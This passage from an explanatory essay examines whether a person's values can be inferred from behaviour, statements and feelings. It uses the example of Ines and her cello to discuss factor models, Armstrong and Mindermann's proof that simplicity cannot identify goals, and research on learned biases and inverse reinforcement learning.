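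A simple chain like this, in which each effect influences only the next, would fail the test for a single cause. If the correlations between neighbours are 0.5, the three products are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625. But self-image produced the same pattern of one large product and two equal small ones, so the correlations alone don't distinguish a chain from a common cause plus another influence.

Changing one effect and watching the others would be more informative. If Ines takes a sedative before every recital for a year, the music will stop moving her. On the common-cause model, she should still praise her daughter's practice and call the cello important, because the sedative blocks only one effect of her valuing it. If the effects sustain one another, her praise and statements should gradually weaken too. In the Swedish experiment, people came to agree with altered versions of their own answers,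 which suggests that statements do have some influence of this kind. However, the experiment measured only later statements, not feelings or praise.

#### Models fitted to real values

Researchers have fitted both kinds of model to answers about values, mostly the broad ones that Schwartz measures. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz) reports that early factor models of the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey did not separate Schwartz's ten values well. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tests a model of his later, more finely divided list with three levels of factors, in which broader values account for narrower ones and the narrowest account for the answers.

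Other studies draw networks that connect values to attitudes or to other values. *Exploring inclusiveness towards immigrants as related to basic values* (Nariman, Luu and Hadarics) used European survey data to relate people's basic values to whether they would admit different groups of immigrants. *(Re-thinking) values and virtues* (Zelli et al., 2026) mapped the links between the personal values of 833 European athletes and the values that the World Anti-Doping Agency calls the spirit of sport.

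This work gives little support to the four-effect proposal because nearly all of it measures one effect, what people say about their values. Even if a factor model fits these answers, their common cause could be a self-image or a habit of ticking the same box rather than a value. The networks are also limited because they link different values, such as security and tradition, rather than the effects of a single value.

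### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Factor analysis also doesn't determine the direction of the hidden value's scale. Changing all four loadings from positive to negative leaves every correlation the same, because each correlation is the product of two loadings and the product of two negatives is positive. The hidden factor could then be how much people hate music, with hatred making them weep less at recitals, praise music less and call it less important. If we know that people praise what they value, this is just the same scale under another name. If we didn't know that, we couldn't tell from the correlations which end of the scale meant valuing music.

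Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a set of goals and a procedure that turns those goals into behaviour, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. They assume the observer already knows all of this behaviour. They then prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some procedure leads from those goals to that behaviour. The proof is short, because a procedure can ignore the goals and always produce the behaviour.

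Ines's evenings therefore fit all of these descriptions:

| Her goals | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does, including two cello sessions a year | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything she does | As badly as possible |
| None | By fixed habits that take no account of goals |
| To play the cello, among other things | Reasonably well, but she gives in to her phone |
| The exact opposite of the goals in the row above | By the same procedure in reverse |

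Adding her words to the evidence doesn't help, because speaking is also behaviour. If she always did what she least wanted to do, she would say that the cello matters because she hates saying it. Feelings raise the same problem, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them because they are not actions. An observer who didn't know how values lead to feelings could suppose that people grieve when they lose what they hate.

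#### Why simplicity doesn't help

The natural reply is that most of these descriptions are absurd, and that we should choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a person's goals and procedure can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. No description that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
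2. Anyone who has the behaviour can produce the perfectly rational description with a few extra lines of program: give one point to whatever she does, nothing to anything else, and have her choose the most points. The descriptions in the second and third rows are just as easy to produce. All three are therefore about as simple as possible.
3. A sensible description contains more information, because it has to specify how large each mistake is.
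4. Reversing both the goals and the procedure takes only a couple of minus signs, so any sensible description has an opposite that is about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the third step with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of these people's goals and mistakes would have to include the size of that difference. They admit that this step is a conjecture. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible description, although that language would have the answer built in.

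The result is awkward for Wentworth and Lorell, who think a person's values are real to the extent that they allow a brief description of the rewards the person's brain produces. Brevity can establish a person's values in this way only if we already assume that the rewards are signs of what the person values rather than of the opposite.

#### Looking inside

If behaviour isn't enough, an observer might look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats almost anything he could hold, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win so that he feels good, and judge from his confidence that he will.

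Someone who could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program might see which explanation is right. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. Interpreting her behaviour now requires interpreting her brain states, so finding people's values through neuroscience is harder than some people hope.

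### Assumptions that restore an answer

People still manage to judge one another's goals, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't learn them from observation alone.

Several researchers have since asked which assumptions would be enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person decides in the same way in similar situations. This rules out decision procedures that change arbitrarily from one evening to the next, but it doesn't rule out someone who always does the worst thing. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows what the person wants in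 some of the situations.

The researchers tested these ideas on simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident. Half of them also made random mistakes. After a program inferred an agent's goals, the researchers worked out the best way to pursue the inferred goals and measured how well this served the agent's real goals. The scores are averages over all the agents, given as a percentage of the best possible result.

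| How the program assumed or learned that agents decide | Score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they always choose the best option | 67% |
| Assumed that they choose better options more often, as in the formula for ratings | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned it without known goals, starting from the assumption that they are rational | 86% |
| Learned it without known goals or that starting point | 3% |

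In the last row, the program had no assumption linking goals to behaviour, and it learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. It had as much data as in the row above and was slightly better at predicting what most of the agents would do next. However, these were simple simulated agents, and the 90% result required known goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples.

A friend could watch what Ines does when her goal is obvious, such as catching the last train home. If she keeps looking at her phone and has to run, the friend has learned something about how she decides, and can allow for it when Ines reads her phone instead of playing the cello. This works only if she is distracted in the same way in both cases, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

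If an observer knows how a person tends to go wrong, the person's mistakes can help reveal what they value. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever their goal, so their path doesn't reveal the goal. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more, so their path shows which one that is.

#### What remains unclear even if people are rational

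Even if we assume that people are rational, many different goals fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer goals from sequences of choices. Suppose that playing always leaves Ines calm and nothing else does. An observer who sees her play can't tell whether she values playing or the calm that follows.

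Economists often deal with this by assuming they already know how much the person values one option in each situation, and that the person's expectations are accurate. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong value for that option can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Another approach is to experiment. An observer can work out a rational person's goals, up to a constant, by seeing them in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results. For example, Ines could move to a flat where playing brings angry neighbours to the door instead of calm. If she keeps playing, she probably wasn't playing only for the calm.

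This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. A second environment helps if we know how she decides, but if we don't, her behaviour in both flats still fits any set of goals.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what suits them. If we assume only that their mistakes become negligible on average, we can learn from their behaviour which option they prefer most in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. The formula for ratings gives more information because it assumes that the worse an option is, the less often people choose it, though few people's mistakes follow that pattern.

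#### More evidence of the same kind

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that even a longer record sometimes can't settle what a person values. Two versions of Ines could leave exactly the same messages and reports of feelings, however long the record, though one would be happier with cello lessons and the other with a new phone. A friend who chooses a present from the record alone has the same chance of choosing the lessons for both versions, and the same chance of choosing the phone. These two chances add up to at most 100%, so the friend must be wrong at least half the time with one of the versions.

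We could tell the versions apart using reliable statements of preference, experiments, or good reasons for ruling one out. But treating a statement as reliable assumes something about how a person's values lead to what they say.

The four-effect proposal relies on assumptions of this kind. It assumes that people grieve rather than rejoice when they lose what they value, and that they praise those who look after it. Lewis would build a definition of valuing from these commonplaces. The theorem means that nobody could have discovered all of them by watching people without assuming any, though it doesn't show that they are false. We can use evidence to correct some of them while relying on the rest. For example, studies of self-image give us reason to put less trust in what people say they value.

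But people don't all make the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1984 research by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Ines's friends could also disagree about whether her evenings on the phone are a weakness or what she wants.
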